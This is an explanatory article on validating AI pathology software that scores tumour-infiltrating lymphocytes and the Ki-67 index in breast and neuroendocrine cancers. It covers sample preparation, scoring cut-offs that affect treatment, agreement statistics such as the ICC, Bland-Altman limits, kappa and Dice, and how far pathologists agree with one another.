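# Clinical validation of AI pathology tools that score tumour infiltration and Ki-67: accuracy, throughput and the evidence hospitals need

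## What the software measures and how it reaches a score

AI pathology tools analyse digital images of patients' tissue. In cancer care, they take over work that pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, have traditionally done by eye at a microscope. Some tools measure how many immune cells have entered a tumour. Others trace where a cancer has grown into surrounding tissue, or calculate the Ki-67 index, roughly the share of tumour cells that are dividing. Doctors use these results to judge how a cancer is likely to behave and, for some patients, to choose treatment.

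*Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the interest in these programs to heavy laboratory workloads, a shortage of trained pathologists, and the fact that pathologists can disagree about the same slide. Much of the research concerns breast cancer, where both the immune-cell score and the Ki-67 index may affect treatment.

### From biopsy to digital image

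Tissue reaches the laboratory either as a biopsy, a small piece of a suspicious area, or as a surgical specimen that contains the whole tumour. It begins to break down as soon as it loses its blood supply. To preserve its structure, staff place it in a formaldehyde solution that links its proteins together, a step called fixation. A pathologist then examines a large specimen with the naked eye and picks the parts worth processing, because no laboratory can put an entire organ on slides. Technicians remove the water from each piece, soak it in paraffin wax, set it in a wax block and shave off sections 2 to 5 thousandths of a millimetre thick. They place each section on a glass slide.

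An unstained section is almost transparent. The routine stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), colours cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the surrounding material pink, which shows the structure of the tissue. Pathologists use it to judge infiltration. They can also recognise cells that are splitting in two, but not the many others that are preparing to divide. To show both, the laboratory uses immunohistochemistry on another section. An antibody attaches to one chosen protein, and a chemical reaction leaves a coloured deposit, usually brown, where it attaches. With an antibody against Ki-67, the nuclei of cells that are dividing or preparing to divide turn brown. A second, paler stain (the counterstain) makes the other nuclei visible.

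A scanner then turns the glass slide into a whole-slide image. According to Dammak and colleagues, a single slide from a large sample can yield more than 100,000 by 100,000 pixels and over 10 gigabytes. The file stores the image at several resolutions so that a viewer can zoom in and out. Two scanners that both work at 40-times magnification may still differ in resolution. If one records a pixel for every 0.5 micrometres of tissue and the other for every 0.25, the same nucleus is twice as many pixels wide in the second image.

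All of this handling affects the score. In *Assessment of Ki67 in Breast Cancer*, Nielsen, Leung and colleagues (2021) set out the recommendations of the International Ki67 in Breast Cancer Working Group, an expert panel that has tried since 2011 to standardise the test. They report that the index falls if tissue waits 16 hours or more before fixation, or if fixation lasts only 3 hours or as long as 14 days. They advise fixing tissue for 6 to 72 hours. Software cannot recover from an image any Ki-67 signal the tissue lost before scanning. A weak counterstain makes the index too high, because negative nuclei are no longer visible and are left out of the total.

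Folds, air bubbles, uneven colour and blur are more visible problems. A pathologist who gets a bad slide can usually ask for a fresh section from the wax block. A program normally has only the image, and it will produce a score from a faulty one unless its makers have built in a check for such faults.

### The two scores, and two meanings of "infiltration"

Ki-67 is a protein found in the nucleus during every phase of the cell cycle except the resting phase. The index is a percentage:

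Ki-67 index = (positive invasive tumour nuclei ÷ all invasive tumour nuclei) × 100

Only invasive cancer cells count in the numerator and denominator of the Ki-67 score. This excludes normal cells, immune cells and the cells of a carcinoma in situ, an early growth still confined to the duct where it began. The strength of the stain makes no difference. *Biomarkers in breast cancer 2024*, a consensus statement from the Spanish oncology and pathology societies, treats a nucleus with any degree of brown as positive.

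The formula does not specify how many nuclei to count or where. *Relationship between the Ki67 index and its area based approximation* (2018) cites advice to count at least 500 nuclei and preferably 1,000. If the true index is 20% and the nuclei are sampled at random, 95 in 100 results will fall within about 3.5 percentage points of it with 500 nuclei, and within about 2.5 with 1,000. Software can count every tumour nucleus on the slide, which nearly eliminates this sampling error. Counting more nuclei does not correct for those the program consistently misclassifies, because these errors do not average out.

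Where to count matters at least as much, because dividing cells tend to cluster. Some rules use the hot spot, the area with the densest positive staining. The working group prefers a global score, for which the pathologist estimates how much of the tumour shows negligible, low, medium or high staining, counts 100 nuclei in each kind of area and takes the weighted average. If 60% of a tumour has an index of 5% and the other 40% has an index of 30%, the global score is 15% and the hot-spot score is 30%, and both are correct. A program's accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which counting rules the program and the pathologists used to score the same slides.

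The immune-cell score comes from the H&E slide. Tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes (TILs) are immune cells that have moved into a tumour. The commonly used stromal TIL score is the percentage of the stroma that these cells occupy. The stroma is the supporting tissue between the nests of cancer cells. An international working group issued recommendations for scoring it in 2015. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in digital pathology of breast cancer, new era of practice?*, describe the method as semi-quantitative, with the reader averaging the relevant areas by eye. A pathologist is normally estimating an area, although news reports often speak of "counting" TILs, among them Xinhua's *AI as good as humans at predicting breast cancer outcomes* (2026).

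Software often counts cells, so its result may be in a different unit from the pathologist's percentage. One program that Li and colleagues discuss reports the density of immune cells in the stroma. Another reports five variables, including the ratio of TILs to tumour cells. These measures may correlate with the pathologist's percentage, but a cut-off set for one does not apply to the others.

Pathologists also use "tumour infiltration" to mean invasion, in which the tumour's own cells push irregularly into the surrounding tissue. Invasion is part of what makes a cancer dangerous, whereas plentiful lymphocytes are a favourable sign in several types of breast cancer. A vendor's claim must specify which of the two it concerns, because good results on invasion would be no evidence that the same product can score lymphocytes. When Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai and Huawei Cloud launched RuiPath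 2.0, a large pathology model, the announcement carried by Internet Info Agency (2026) clearly listed "depth of invasion" among the features that the model marks. A brochure that promises only "accurate detection of tumour infiltration" leaves the meaning unclear.

### How a program gets from image to number

The software usually calculates these scores in a series of separate steps. Most of the steps use deep learning, in which a neural network learns from examples that pathologists have marked by hand. Some programs instead go straight from the image to a prediction, with no intermediate result that a person could check.

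The program first excludes bare glass, folds, bubbles and out-of-focus areas, which it cannot use. The remaining area is too large to process in one piece, so the program cuts it into small square tiles and later combines the results. It can miss a nucleus that lies across the edge of a tile.

Next, the software outlines the invasive tumour. For a TIL score it must also outline the stroma, and leave out dead tissue and carcinoma in situ. This is hard even for good programs. *Analysis of computational tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes in breast cancer* (van Rijthoven, Aswolinskiy and colleagues, 2026) tested the entries to TIGER, an international competition to build open-source TIL software. It compared the programs' outlines with hand-drawn ones in 286 regions from 195 slides, using the Dice score. This is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so perfect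 agreement gives 1. The programs averaged 0.71 for tumour and 0.75 for stroma.

Within the outlined area, the program finds individual nuclei and classifies them. On a Ki-67 slide, it determines whether each nucleus belongs to a tumour cell and whether it is brown. Any brown counts, so faintly stained nuclei are the hardest to classify, and a slightly different stain or scanner can move many of them across the program's colour threshold. On an H&E slide, the program distinguishes lymphocytes from everything else. It then calculates the score using simple arithmetic, which is the only step unlikely to go wrong.

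An error made early in the chain affects every later step. Suppose a tumour region contains 1,000 invasive tumour nuclei, 180 of them positive, so the correct index is 18%. If the program draws its outline too wide and includes 200 other nuclei, 60 of them positive, it counts 240 positive nuclei among 1,200 and reports 20%, a cut-off that many clinicians use. The score is wrong even though the program detected every nucleus and judged every colour correctly.

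The size of such an error depends on the share of wrongly included nuclei in the total and how far their positive rate differs from the tumour's. Here they make up one sixth of the total and 30% of them are positive, 12 points more than in the tumour, so the index rises by 2 points. If all 200 had been negative, the program would have reported 180 out of 1,200, or 15%. If 36 had been positive, it would have reported exactly 18%, and nobody could have detected the error from the score alone. It is therefore worth checking the outlines a program draws as well as its final figures.

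Scoring the wrong cells or tissue is a common error in practice. Dammak and colleagues warn against scoring markers on the wrong cells, and note that healthy regenerating tissue normally has a high Ki-67 index. Li and colleagues report that the most common cause of disagreement between software and manual TIL scores is the inclusion of areas that should have been excluded, such as dead tissue.

### Analytical validity, clinical validity and clinical utility

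Specialists in medical testing ask three separate questions about a test, because a program can match a pathologist's count very closely and still be of no use to patients. Nielsen and colleagues apply these questions to Ki-67. Analytical validity is whether the test measures what it claims to measure, accurately and repeatably. Clinical validity is whether the result separates patients into groups that differ in biology or in outcome, such as how often the cancer returns. Clinical utility is whether patients do better when doctors use the test than when they don't.

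A Ki-67 index can predict whether breast cancer will return (clinical validity) without helping doctors choose a better treatment (clinical utility). In the POETIC trial, women took a hormone-blocking drug for two weeks before surgery. Among those who began with an index above 10%, the cancer returned within five years in 8.4% of the women whose index fell below that level and in 21.5% of those whose index stayed above it. In Z1031, another trial of drug treatment before surgery, doctors moved women whose index remained above 10% to chemotherapy, but the chemotherapy cleared the invasive cancer in only 5.7% of them.

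The working group (Nielsen and colleagues) accepts that Ki-67 has clinical validity in breast cancer, but finds clinical utility only in deciding whether certain patients with early disease can do without chemotherapy.

### What the scores decide

That situation concerns early tumours that carry receptors for oestrogen and lack high levels of HER2, a growth-promoting protein. The panel holds that, in these patients, an index of 5% or less can support leaving out chemotherapy and an index of 30% or more can support giving it. It advises against using Ki-67 for the decision between those values, because pathologists agreed too poorly on which tumours were "high" or "low". *Advances in Early Breast Cancer Risk Profiling* (2023) describes similarly restrictive guidance from the American Society of Clinical Oncology, under which doctors may consider Ki-67 alongside other factors in postmenopausal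 women with early disease when tests of gene activity are not available.

Many clinicians nevertheless use a cut-off inside the disputed range. An index of 20% commonly separates luminal A tumours, the slower-growing group among cancers with hormone receptors, from luminal B. *Molecular Proliferation Marker Ki-67 in Breast Cancer* (2026) still uses this cut-off. ESMO's *Low incidence of local recurrence when omitting radiotherapy after breast conserving surgery*, which describes the LUMINA trial, gives 13.25% as the upper limit for luminal A. The trial followed 500 women aged 55 or over with small, low-risk luminal A tumours who had surgery and hormone treatment but no radiotherapy. After five years the cancer had come back in the same breast in 2.3% of them, according to *Omitting Radiotherapy after Breast Conserving Surgery in Luminal A Breast Cancer*. A tumour with an index of 15% would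 count as luminal A under the 20% cut-off but would be above the 13.25% limit.

For about 17 months, the 20% cut-off was also a US eligibility requirement for abemaciclib, a drug that blocks proteins that drive cell division. On 12 October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug as an addition to hormone treatment after surgery for early, high-risk breast cancer. The cancer had to be positive for hormone receptors, negative for HER2 and present in the lymph nodes, with a Ki-67 score of at least 20% on an approved test. The agency approved such a test, made by Agilent, on the same day. The evidence for the drug came from the randomised monarchE trial. Among 2,003 high-risk patients with a score of 20% or more, 86.1% of those given abemaciclib were alive and free of invasive disease after three years, compared with 79.0% of those given hormone treatment alone.

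On 3 March 2023 the FDA removed the Ki-67 requirement for abemaciclib. High risk now meant cancer in four or more lymph nodes, or in one to three nodes with either a grade 3 tumour or one at least 50 millimetres across. Newer trial figures help to explain the change. Abemaciclib cut the rate of recurrence or death by about 35% in the 5,120 patients who met that definition, whatever their Ki-67 score, compared with about 37% in the earlier analysis of those with high scores. The comparison is imperfect because the larger group includes the high scorers and was followed for longer, but it gives little sign that the cut-off had identified the patients whom the drug helps. The FDA left out of the approval a separate, smaller group who had entered the trial with fewer risk features and a Ki-67 score of at least 20%. In that group, 10 of 253 patients on abemaciclib died, compared with 5 of 264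 on hormone treatment alone.

Laboratories had meanwhile been preparing for the test. In Canada, *Ki67 in Breast Cancer Assay* (Faragalla, Plotkin and colleagues, 2023) gave advice on Ki-67 testing, prompted by the approval of abemaciclib. It appeared on 6 March 2023, three days after the United States dropped its requirement for the test. Hospitals may still see sales material from those years that gives abemaciclib as a reason to buy Ki-67 software, but that reason no longer applies in the United States.

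Ki-67 is better established in neuroendocrine tumours of the digestive tract, which arise from hormone-producing cells, because it helps to set their grade. Under the World Health Organization's classification, an index below 3% means grade 1, from 3% to 20% grade 2, and above 20% grade 3, unless the number of visibly dividing cells indicates a higher grade. Near the 3% boundary, a program that misjudges four nuclei out of 1,000 can change a tumour's grade, since 28 positive nuclei make it grade 1 and 32 make it grade 2.

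TILs matter most in triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks both hormone receptors and high levels of HER2. Patients with more lymphocytes in the stroma tend to have a better outlook. *Including tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes into the PREDICT prognostic model* (Wang, Criscitiello and Curigliano, 2026) added the stromal TIL score to an existing survival model, using records of 3,698 women. Among those who had not received chemotherapy, the new model correctly identified a net 19 to 60 more women per 1,000 as low-risk and 3 to 10 more as high-risk, depending on the risk threshold. This is good evidence of clinical validity, and it suggests that some women could safely avoid chemotherapy. However, the data come from past patients, and only a study that withholds chemotherapy based on the score can confirm this.

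Software may measure something slightly different from what pathologists measure, so its score may not predict survival even when theirs does. In May 2026 van Rijthoven and colleagues wrote that there was not yet enough confidence in the clinical validity of any computational TIL method for it to be used in daily practice. By the end of August, Xinhua had reported on two Australian-led studies in which AI scores gave much the same information about prognosis as pathologists' scores.

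## What the measures of agreement show and hide

Most validation studies have software and pathologists score the same slides, then summarise how well the scores match in one or two statistics. The pathologists' scores are usually the reference standard against which the tool is judged. The choice of statistic matters a great deal, as an invented example shows. Five patients each have a Ki-67 score from a pathologist and another from a program whose score is always 1.5 times the pathologist's.

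| Patient | Pathologist | Software | Difference (points) | Group at a 20% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% | 5 | Both low |
| B | 14% | 21% | 7 | Pathologist low, software high |
| C | 18% | 27% | 9 | Pathologist low, software high |
| D | 24% | 36% | 12 | Both high |
| E | 30% | 45% | 15 | Both high |

If the cut-off decides treatment, patients B and C would be treated differently depending on who scored the slide. Yet the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and correlation is a widely quoted measure of agreement.

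### Correlation and the intraclass correlation coefficient

Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely pairs of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are a patient's two scores, x̄ and ȳ are the averages, and Σ means the sum over all patients. The result, r, lies between −1 and 1. The five pairs give an r of exactly 1.0 because every software score is 1.5 times the pathologist's, so the points form a straight line. Points on any upward-sloping straight line give an r of 1.0, but the scores agree only if the points fall on the line where x equals y.

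Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, raised this objection and added that r depends on how much the patients vary. They compared two meters that measure how fast people can breathe out. Across all 17 people r was 0.94, but it was 0.88 among those with readings below 500 litres a minute and 0.90 among the rest. They pointed out that it would be absurd to conclude that the meters agreed less well within each group than across all 17 people. Similarly, a Ki-67 study that includes many tumours with very low and very high scores will produce a higher r than a study of tumours with mid-range scores, even with the same software.

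The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is stricter. It is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients, and it normally lies between 0 and 1. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, compare its two main versions for data that may contain bias:

Absolute-agreement ICC = V(patients) ÷ [V(patients) + V(bias) + V(noise)]

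Consistency ICC = V(patients) ÷ [V(patients) + V(noise)]

V is variance, the square of the standard deviation. V(bias) arises when one reader scores systematically higher than another, and V(noise) is the remaining, unpredictable variance.

For the five patients, the consistency ICC is 0.92 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.64. A program that added 10 points to every score would have a consistency ICC of 1.0, so the consistency ICC is of little use when a fixed cut-off decides treatment. Liljequist and colleagues advise reporting both versions when bias is present, because the gap between them reveals the bias.

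Both versions of the ICC still depend on the mix of patients. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points and there is no bias. If the patients' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the ICC is 225 ÷ 250, or 0.90. If the patients are more alike, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the ICC falls to 25 ÷ 50, or 0.50, even though the software is just as accurate.

Sales material often gives little more than these coefficients. ASI's *Agreement analysis between manual and computational scoring of Ki-67 in breast cancer*, which summarises a test of the company's HiPath Pro platform, reports an r of 0.973 and an ICC of 0.917. It omits the number of slides, the version of the ICC and the size of the differences in percentage points. The software may well be excellent, but a program that scores several percentage points too high could produce the same two figures.

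### Bias and limits of agreement

A hospital needs to know how many percentage points apart the two scores are likely to be. Bland and Altman's method answers this directly. For each patient, subtract one score from the other. The average difference, d̄, is the bias. The standard deviation of the differences, s, gives the limits of agreement:

Limits of agreement = d̄ ± 1.96 × s

If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall between these limits. In the table the bias is 9.6 points and s is 4.0, so the limits are about 2 and 17 points. For the two breathing meters, the bias was only −2 litres a minute, but the limits were −80 and +76. Bland and Altman judged limits this wide unacceptable for clinical use, despite the correlation of 0.94.

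The bias alone can hide errors on individual slides. A program that reads 8 points too high on half the slides and 8 points too low on the other half has a bias of zero.

Bland and Altman also recommend plotting each difference against the average of the two scores, which shows whether the difference changes as scores rise. In the table it grows from 5 points to 15. Where differences grow in proportion to the score, they suggest taking logarithms first, so that the limits of agreement become ratios. Here the ratio is 1.5 for every patient, so dividing the software's scores by 1.5 would make the two sets agree perfectly. In real data the ratio varies between patients, and the method can't be applied directly to scores of zero, which have no logarithm.

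The acceptable width of the limits of agreement is a clinical judgement. A difference of 1 percentage point is trivial in a breast tumour with a Ki-67 index of 45%, but it can change the grade of a neuroendocrine tumour near the 3% boundary. Wide limits may also come from variation in the pathologist's own scoring. If a pathologist would score the same slide differently next month, even a perfect program could not agree with both scores.

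### Agreement at a cut-off

When a cut-off divides patients into groups, the simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of patients whom both readers put in the same group. In the table it is 3 out of 5, or 60%, but a different cut-off can change this figure. With the same scores, the readers would disagree about one patient at a cut-off of 30% and about none at 10%.

Some agreement happens by chance, especially when most patients belong to one group. Cohen's kappa (κ) adjusts for this when there are two readers:

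κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reader uses each category. In the table, the pathologist calls 40% of patients high and the software calls 80% high. By chance, they would agree on "high" in 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% of cases and on "low" in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%, so Pe is 0.44. Kappa is (0.60 − 0.44) ÷ (1 − 0.44), or 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

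Kappa can change sharply with the mix of patients. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, constructed two sets of 100 cases, with two readers agreeing on 85 cases in each set. When each reader puts about half the cases in each category, kappa is 0.70. When one reader puts 85 cases in a category and the other puts 90 in the same category, kappa falls to 0.32. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, this effect becomes a risk when one result makes up more than 60% of cases. Both papers recommend alternative statistics that vary less with the mix.

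The low kappa is still useful to a hospital because it warns of poor agreement on the rarer category. In the second set, one reader puts 15 cases in that category and the other puts 10 there, but they agree on only 5. Agreement on the rarer category is therefore 2 × 5 ÷ (15 + 10), or 40%, compared with 91% on the common one. If the rarer category is "high Ki-67", these are the patients whose treatment the score may change. Readers can calculate agreement for each category if a study prints the full two-by-two table.

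Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more readers. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) sets out the calculation. Po is the share of reader pairs that agree on a slide, averaged over all slides. Pe is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all the readings. If three readers score ten slides, for example, they might all say "low" on six, all say "high" on two, and split two to one in favour of "high" on the other two. One pair in three agrees on a split slide, so Po is (8 + ⅔) ÷ 10, or 0.87. Ten of the 30 readings are "high", so Pe is (⅓)² + (⅔)², or 0.56, and kappa is 0.70.

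The ICC and kappa can rank the same readers differently. In *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation*, Solass, Desteffani and colleagues (2026) had three medical students and two pathologists in Bern score 50 breast cancers, first without software. In these unaided readings, the ICC for Ki-67 was 0.78 among the students and 0.74 between the pathologists. At a 15% cut-off, Fleiss' kappa was 0.18 for the students and 0.58 for the pathologists. The ICC uses the full range of scores, while kappa here depends only on whether each score falls above or below 15%.

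Sensitivity and specificity treat the reference standard as correct:

Sensitivity = tumours that both call high ÷ all tumours the reference standard calls high

Specificity = tumours that both call low ÷ all tumours the reference standard calls low

In the table, sensitivity is 2 out of 2, or 100%, and specificity is 1 out of 3, or 33%. The program misses no high tumour because it scores every tumour too high, so its sensitivity is uninformative without its specificity.

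All these measures look better when few tumours lie near the cut-off. For example, unbiased software might produce scores that differ from the pathologist's with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With a 20% cut-off, it would put about 31% of tumours that the pathologist scores at 18% in the wrong group, but fewer than 1% of those scored at 10%. It would agree with the pathologist on about 96% of a sample with 90 tumours at 10% and 10 at 18%, but on about 84% if the sample had 50 of each. In Bern, the software's Ki-67 group differed from the original clinical report in 11 of 50 cases, with the most disagreement near the cut-off.

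### Counting error and the choice of area

Some disagreement about Ki-67 is unavoidable because pathologists count only a sample of nuclei. Suppose a share p of a tumour's nuclei is positive and someone counts n of them at random. Under the binomial formula, which describes repeated yes-or-no draws, the number of positive nuclei has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the number by n gives the index, whose standard deviation is √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]. About 95% of counts will therefore fall within this range:

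p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

If the true Ki-67 index is 20%, a count of 500 nuclei has a standard error of 1.79 percentage points, and about 95% of such counts will fall between 16.5% and 23.5%. With 2,000 nuclei, the range narrows to between 18.2% and 21.8%, because halving the error takes four times as many nuclei. If the true index is 3%, which is the boundary between neuroendocrine grades 1 and 2, a count of 500 will typically give anything from 1.5% to 4.5%, so the same tumour could be assigned either grade.

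For *Automated quantitative analysis of Ki-67 staining and HE images recognition and registration*, staff labelled the tumour cells on ten slides by hand, an average of about 199,000 per slide. With that many cells, the counting error on a Ki-67 index of 20% is less than 0.2 percentage points. But if the pathologists in a study count only 500 nuclei per tumour, their counting error alone will spread the differences between their scores and the software's by about 3.5 points either way when the index is near 20%, however accurate the software is.

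The binomial formula leaves out the error from choosing which area to count, which can be much larger. Besusparis, Plancoulaine and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of tissue sampling on accuracy of Ki67 immunohistochemistry evaluation*, divided images of 297 breast cancers into hexagons, repeatedly drew some at random, and compared their Ki-67 index with that of the whole tumour. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the index, or 2 percentage points for an index of 20%, took about 4,000 nuclei, with 3,000 needed in evenly stained tumours and 7,000 in patchy ones. The binomial formula gives only 400 for the same index. Neighbouring nuclei tend to resemble each other, so a cluster of 500 provides less information than 500 scattered across the tumour.

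Counting more nuclei can change what the index measures. Romero, Bendahl and colleagues (2014), in *A novel model for Ki67 assessment in breast cancer*, started counting in the hot spot of each of 100 samples. At a 20% cut-off, 50 samples scored high after 200 nuclei, 44 after 400 and 34 after 1,000. The longer counts spread from the hot spot into less active tissue, so although counting error shrank, the result moved from a hot-spot score towards an average for the tumour.

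A pathologist's stromal TIL score is an estimate of area, so the binomial formula does not apply to it, but the score still depends on which region the pathologist chooses.

### From cells and outlines to patients

Developers often report accuracy per nucleus or per image patch, because a single slide supplies thousands of each. These figures don't translate directly into accuracy per patient. Suppose a tumour has 1,000 nuclei, 180 of them positive, and the software correctly classifies 95% of both the positive and the negative nuclei. It misses 9 positives but adds 41 false ones, so it reports 21.2% instead of 18%, which puts the patient in the wrong group if the cutoff is 20%. A program that misclassified 100 nuclei in each direction would be only 80% accurate, yet it would report exactly 18%.

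Large numbers of patches can also make a study look more certain than it is, because patches from one slide share the same patient, stain and scanner. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) lists such dependence between test cases among the data properties that researchers overlook. If software is right on 95% of 10,000 independent patches, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points. If the patches come from 20 patients and the software is right for 19 of them, the plausible range for its accuracy per patient is about 76% to 99%.

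Studies usually measure how well two outlines of a region, such as invasive tumour or stroma, agree with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two outlined areas. Some studies instead report intersection over union, which is the shared area divided by the total area the two outlines cover. When the outlines overlap only partly, intersection over union is lower than the Dice score. For example, a Dice score of 0.71 corresponds to an intersection over union of 0.55.

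Large regions dominate the Dice score. Suppose a pathologist outlines a main tumour of 98 square millimetres and a separate focus of 2. If the software traces the main tumour perfectly but misses the focus, the Dice score is still 2 × 98 ÷ (100 + 98), or 0.99. If the missed focus is the hot spot, the Ki-67 score could be badly wrong. If the purpose is to find invasion, the software may have missed the most important part of the slide. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same problem with a program that has near-perfect sensitivity per pixel but misses whole lesions.

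The Dice score can understate accuracy on small regions. If the software draws a square 100 pixels wide but places it 2 pixels too far right and 2 too low, the score is 0.96. The same error with a square 10 pixels wide gives 0.64, even though the software has found the right spot. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) recommends treating very small structures as a detection problem, in which a study counts how many the software finds and how many false ones it adds.

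### How much a small study can prove

Suppose software and pathologists agree on 57 of 60 patients, or 95%. A different 60 patients would probably give a slightly different figure, and a 95% confidence interval shows the range of true agreement rates that fit the result. The simple binomial formula gives an upper end above 100%, which is impossible. Wilson's formula avoids this:

[p + z²÷2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)÷n + z²÷4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²÷n), with z = 1.96

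If the software agrees with pathologists on 57 of 60 patients, the agreement rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 98%. The true rate of disagreement could be as low as one patient in 50 or as high as one in seven. With 570 agreements in 600 patients, the interval would be about 93% to 96%.

The uncertainty is greater for subgroups. If 12 of the 60 tumours score high and the software finds 11 of them, its sensitivity is 92%, with a confidence interval of 65% to 99%. Readers who look only at a study's total size can therefore overestimate how precisely it measures accuracy for the patients whose results matter most.

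Kappa, the ICC and the limits of agreement need confidence intervals too. With 17 people, Bland and Altman's upper limit of agreement of 76 litres a minute had an interval of 41 to 110. Solass and colleagues give no intervals for kappa because their statistical software did not supply them. They report p-values instead, which test only whether agreement is better than chance, a very low standard for people scoring the same slides.

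### The minimum a study should report

Gerke (2020), in *Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis*, compared seven proposals for reporting such studies. They broadly agreed that researchers should decide in advance what limits would be acceptable, and should give the bias and both limits with 95% confidence intervals. The first requirement is easy to neglect: Gerke acknowledges that the study used as the paper's own worked example had not met it. For software that scores Ki-67 or TILs, a reasonable minimum is:

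- the number of patients as well as slides, how the researchers chose them, and how many slides the software failed to score
- the spread of scores, including how many lie close to each cut-off
- the counting rule and the reference standard, with the pathologists' agreement with one another on the same slides
- a plot of the differences, with the bias and limits of agreement in percentage points and the limits that the researchers had decided to accept
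- the absolute-agreement ICC
- the full table of high and low results at every cut-off that affects treatment, with sensitivity, specificity and kappa
- for outlined regions, the Dice score together with the number of separate areas missed or wrongly added
- a 95% confidence interval for every main result, calculated per patient

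## How far pathologists agree with one another

A comparison between software and pathologists means little without a measure of how closely pathologists agree with one another on the same slides. For Ki-67, the fullest evidence comes from the International Ki67 in Breast Cancer Working Group, which has tested this agreement in several stages.

### Ki-67 with and without a common method

The group began with tissue microarrays, slides that carry small discs of tissue from many tumours. The discs are so small that readers have little choice about where to count. In the first study, summarised by Nielsen and colleagues, several expert laboratories each used their own method to score 100 breast cancers. Laboratories that scored the same slides twice got very similar results both times, with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.94. The ICC between laboratories was only 0.71, even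 though one central laboratory had stained all the slides. It fell to 0.59 when each laboratory also did its own staining.

The group then fixed the order in which readers count nuclei and wrote an online exercise that teaches them which cells belong to the tumour and how pale a brown nucleus can be and still count as positive. With this training, *An international study to increase concordance in Ki67 scoring* (Polley, Leung and colleagues, 2015) reported an ICC of 0.94 between laboratories.

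Diagnosis is harder, because the pathologist has a larger piece of tissue and must choose where to count. *Analytical validation of a standardized scoring protocol for Ki67* (Leung, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) tested the common method on core biopsies, the thin cylinders of tissue removed with a hollow needle. Twenty-two laboratories in 11 countries scored 30 cancers. *Analytical validation of a standardised scoring protocol for Ki67 immunohistochemistry* (Leung, Nielsen and colleagues, 2019) covered surgical specimens from 30 cancers, scored by 23 pathologists in 12 countries.

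| Tissue | Staining | Scoring method | ICC between readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microarray | Each laboratory's own | Each laboratory's own | 0.59 |
| Microarray | Central | Each laboratory's own | 0.71 |
| Microarray | Central | Common method | 0.94 |
| Core biopsy | Central | Common method, global | 0.87 |
| Core biopsy | Central | Common method, hot spot | 0.84 |
| Surgical specimen | Central | Common method, global | 0.87 |
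| Surgical specimen | Central | Common method, hot spot | 0.83 |

In both later studies, the researchers wanted the lower end of the ICC's 95% interval to reach 0.8. They called 0.7999 a marginal failure in 2016 and 0.799 a marginal success in 2019, so the ICCs themselves are more informative than these verdicts.

Agreement is probably lower in ordinary practice than in the last five rows, because the readers were trained volunteers and the staining was uniform. Focke, Gläser and colleagues (2013), in *ESP Abstracts 2013*, had six laboratories stain the same 34 tissue samples by their usual procedures and then counted all the slides at one centre. In 16 of the samples, the highest and lowest results differed by more than 20 percentage points. Software that counted every nucleus correctly would still have reproduced these differences. The working group had concluded from its first study that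 scoring matters considerably more than staining, but that may be true only of expert laboratories.

Even a single laboratory may not reproduce its own result when it repeats the whole test. In *Reproducibility of Immunohistochemical Testing of Estrogen Receptors, Progesterone Receptors*, ten laboratories in Vietnam tested the same breast cancers twice. The two Ki-67 scores were identical in only 13 of 36 cases, and agreement was worse than for each of the three other proteins studied.

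### Estimating, counting a hot spot and counting across the tumour

The quickest way to score Ki-67 is to estimate the percentage of stained tumour cells by eye. Nielsen and colleagues note that no published method based on such estimates has met all their criteria for a proper test, which include enough independent readers, tumours covering the full range of scores and a target set in advance. Estimation may still work better than this suggests.

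Global scoring gave slightly higher ICCs than hot-spot counting in both of the later studies. With only 30 tumours in each study, the difference could be due to chance, but it is plausible because a global score is less sensitive to the exact position of any one area. On one biopsy, two readers chose hot spots in very slightly different places and obtained scores of 8.6% and 26%.

On surgical specimens, the global method took a median of 9 minutes, including the choice of areas, compared with 6 minutes for a hot spot. A pathologist who only needs to know whether the index has reached a cut-off can sometimes stop early. For example, if the plan is to count 400 nuclei and 40 of the first 100 are positive, the unweighted score will be at least 10%.

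Leung and colleagues examined the biopsies with the largest disagreements and found that some readers had counted carcinoma in situ or stromal cells, and that some needed to repeat the training. More training could correct these errors, but it would help less when a tumour has several hot spots with different scores or when positive nuclei cluster in one part of the counted area.

### Which Ki-67 results are reliable enough to use

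Agreement was worst in the range where clinicians usually place their cut-offs. In the biopsy study, 19 of the 30 tumours had a score between 10% and 20% from at least one laboratory, but none had a score in that range from every laboratory. Kappa was near 0.6 for cut-offs in this range.

Based on these results, the working group advises acting only on an index of 5% or less, or of 30% or more. Its readers agreed almost unanimously on whether the index was low or high in such tumours. The group makes an exception for centres that have carefully calibrated their own test against patients' outcomes.

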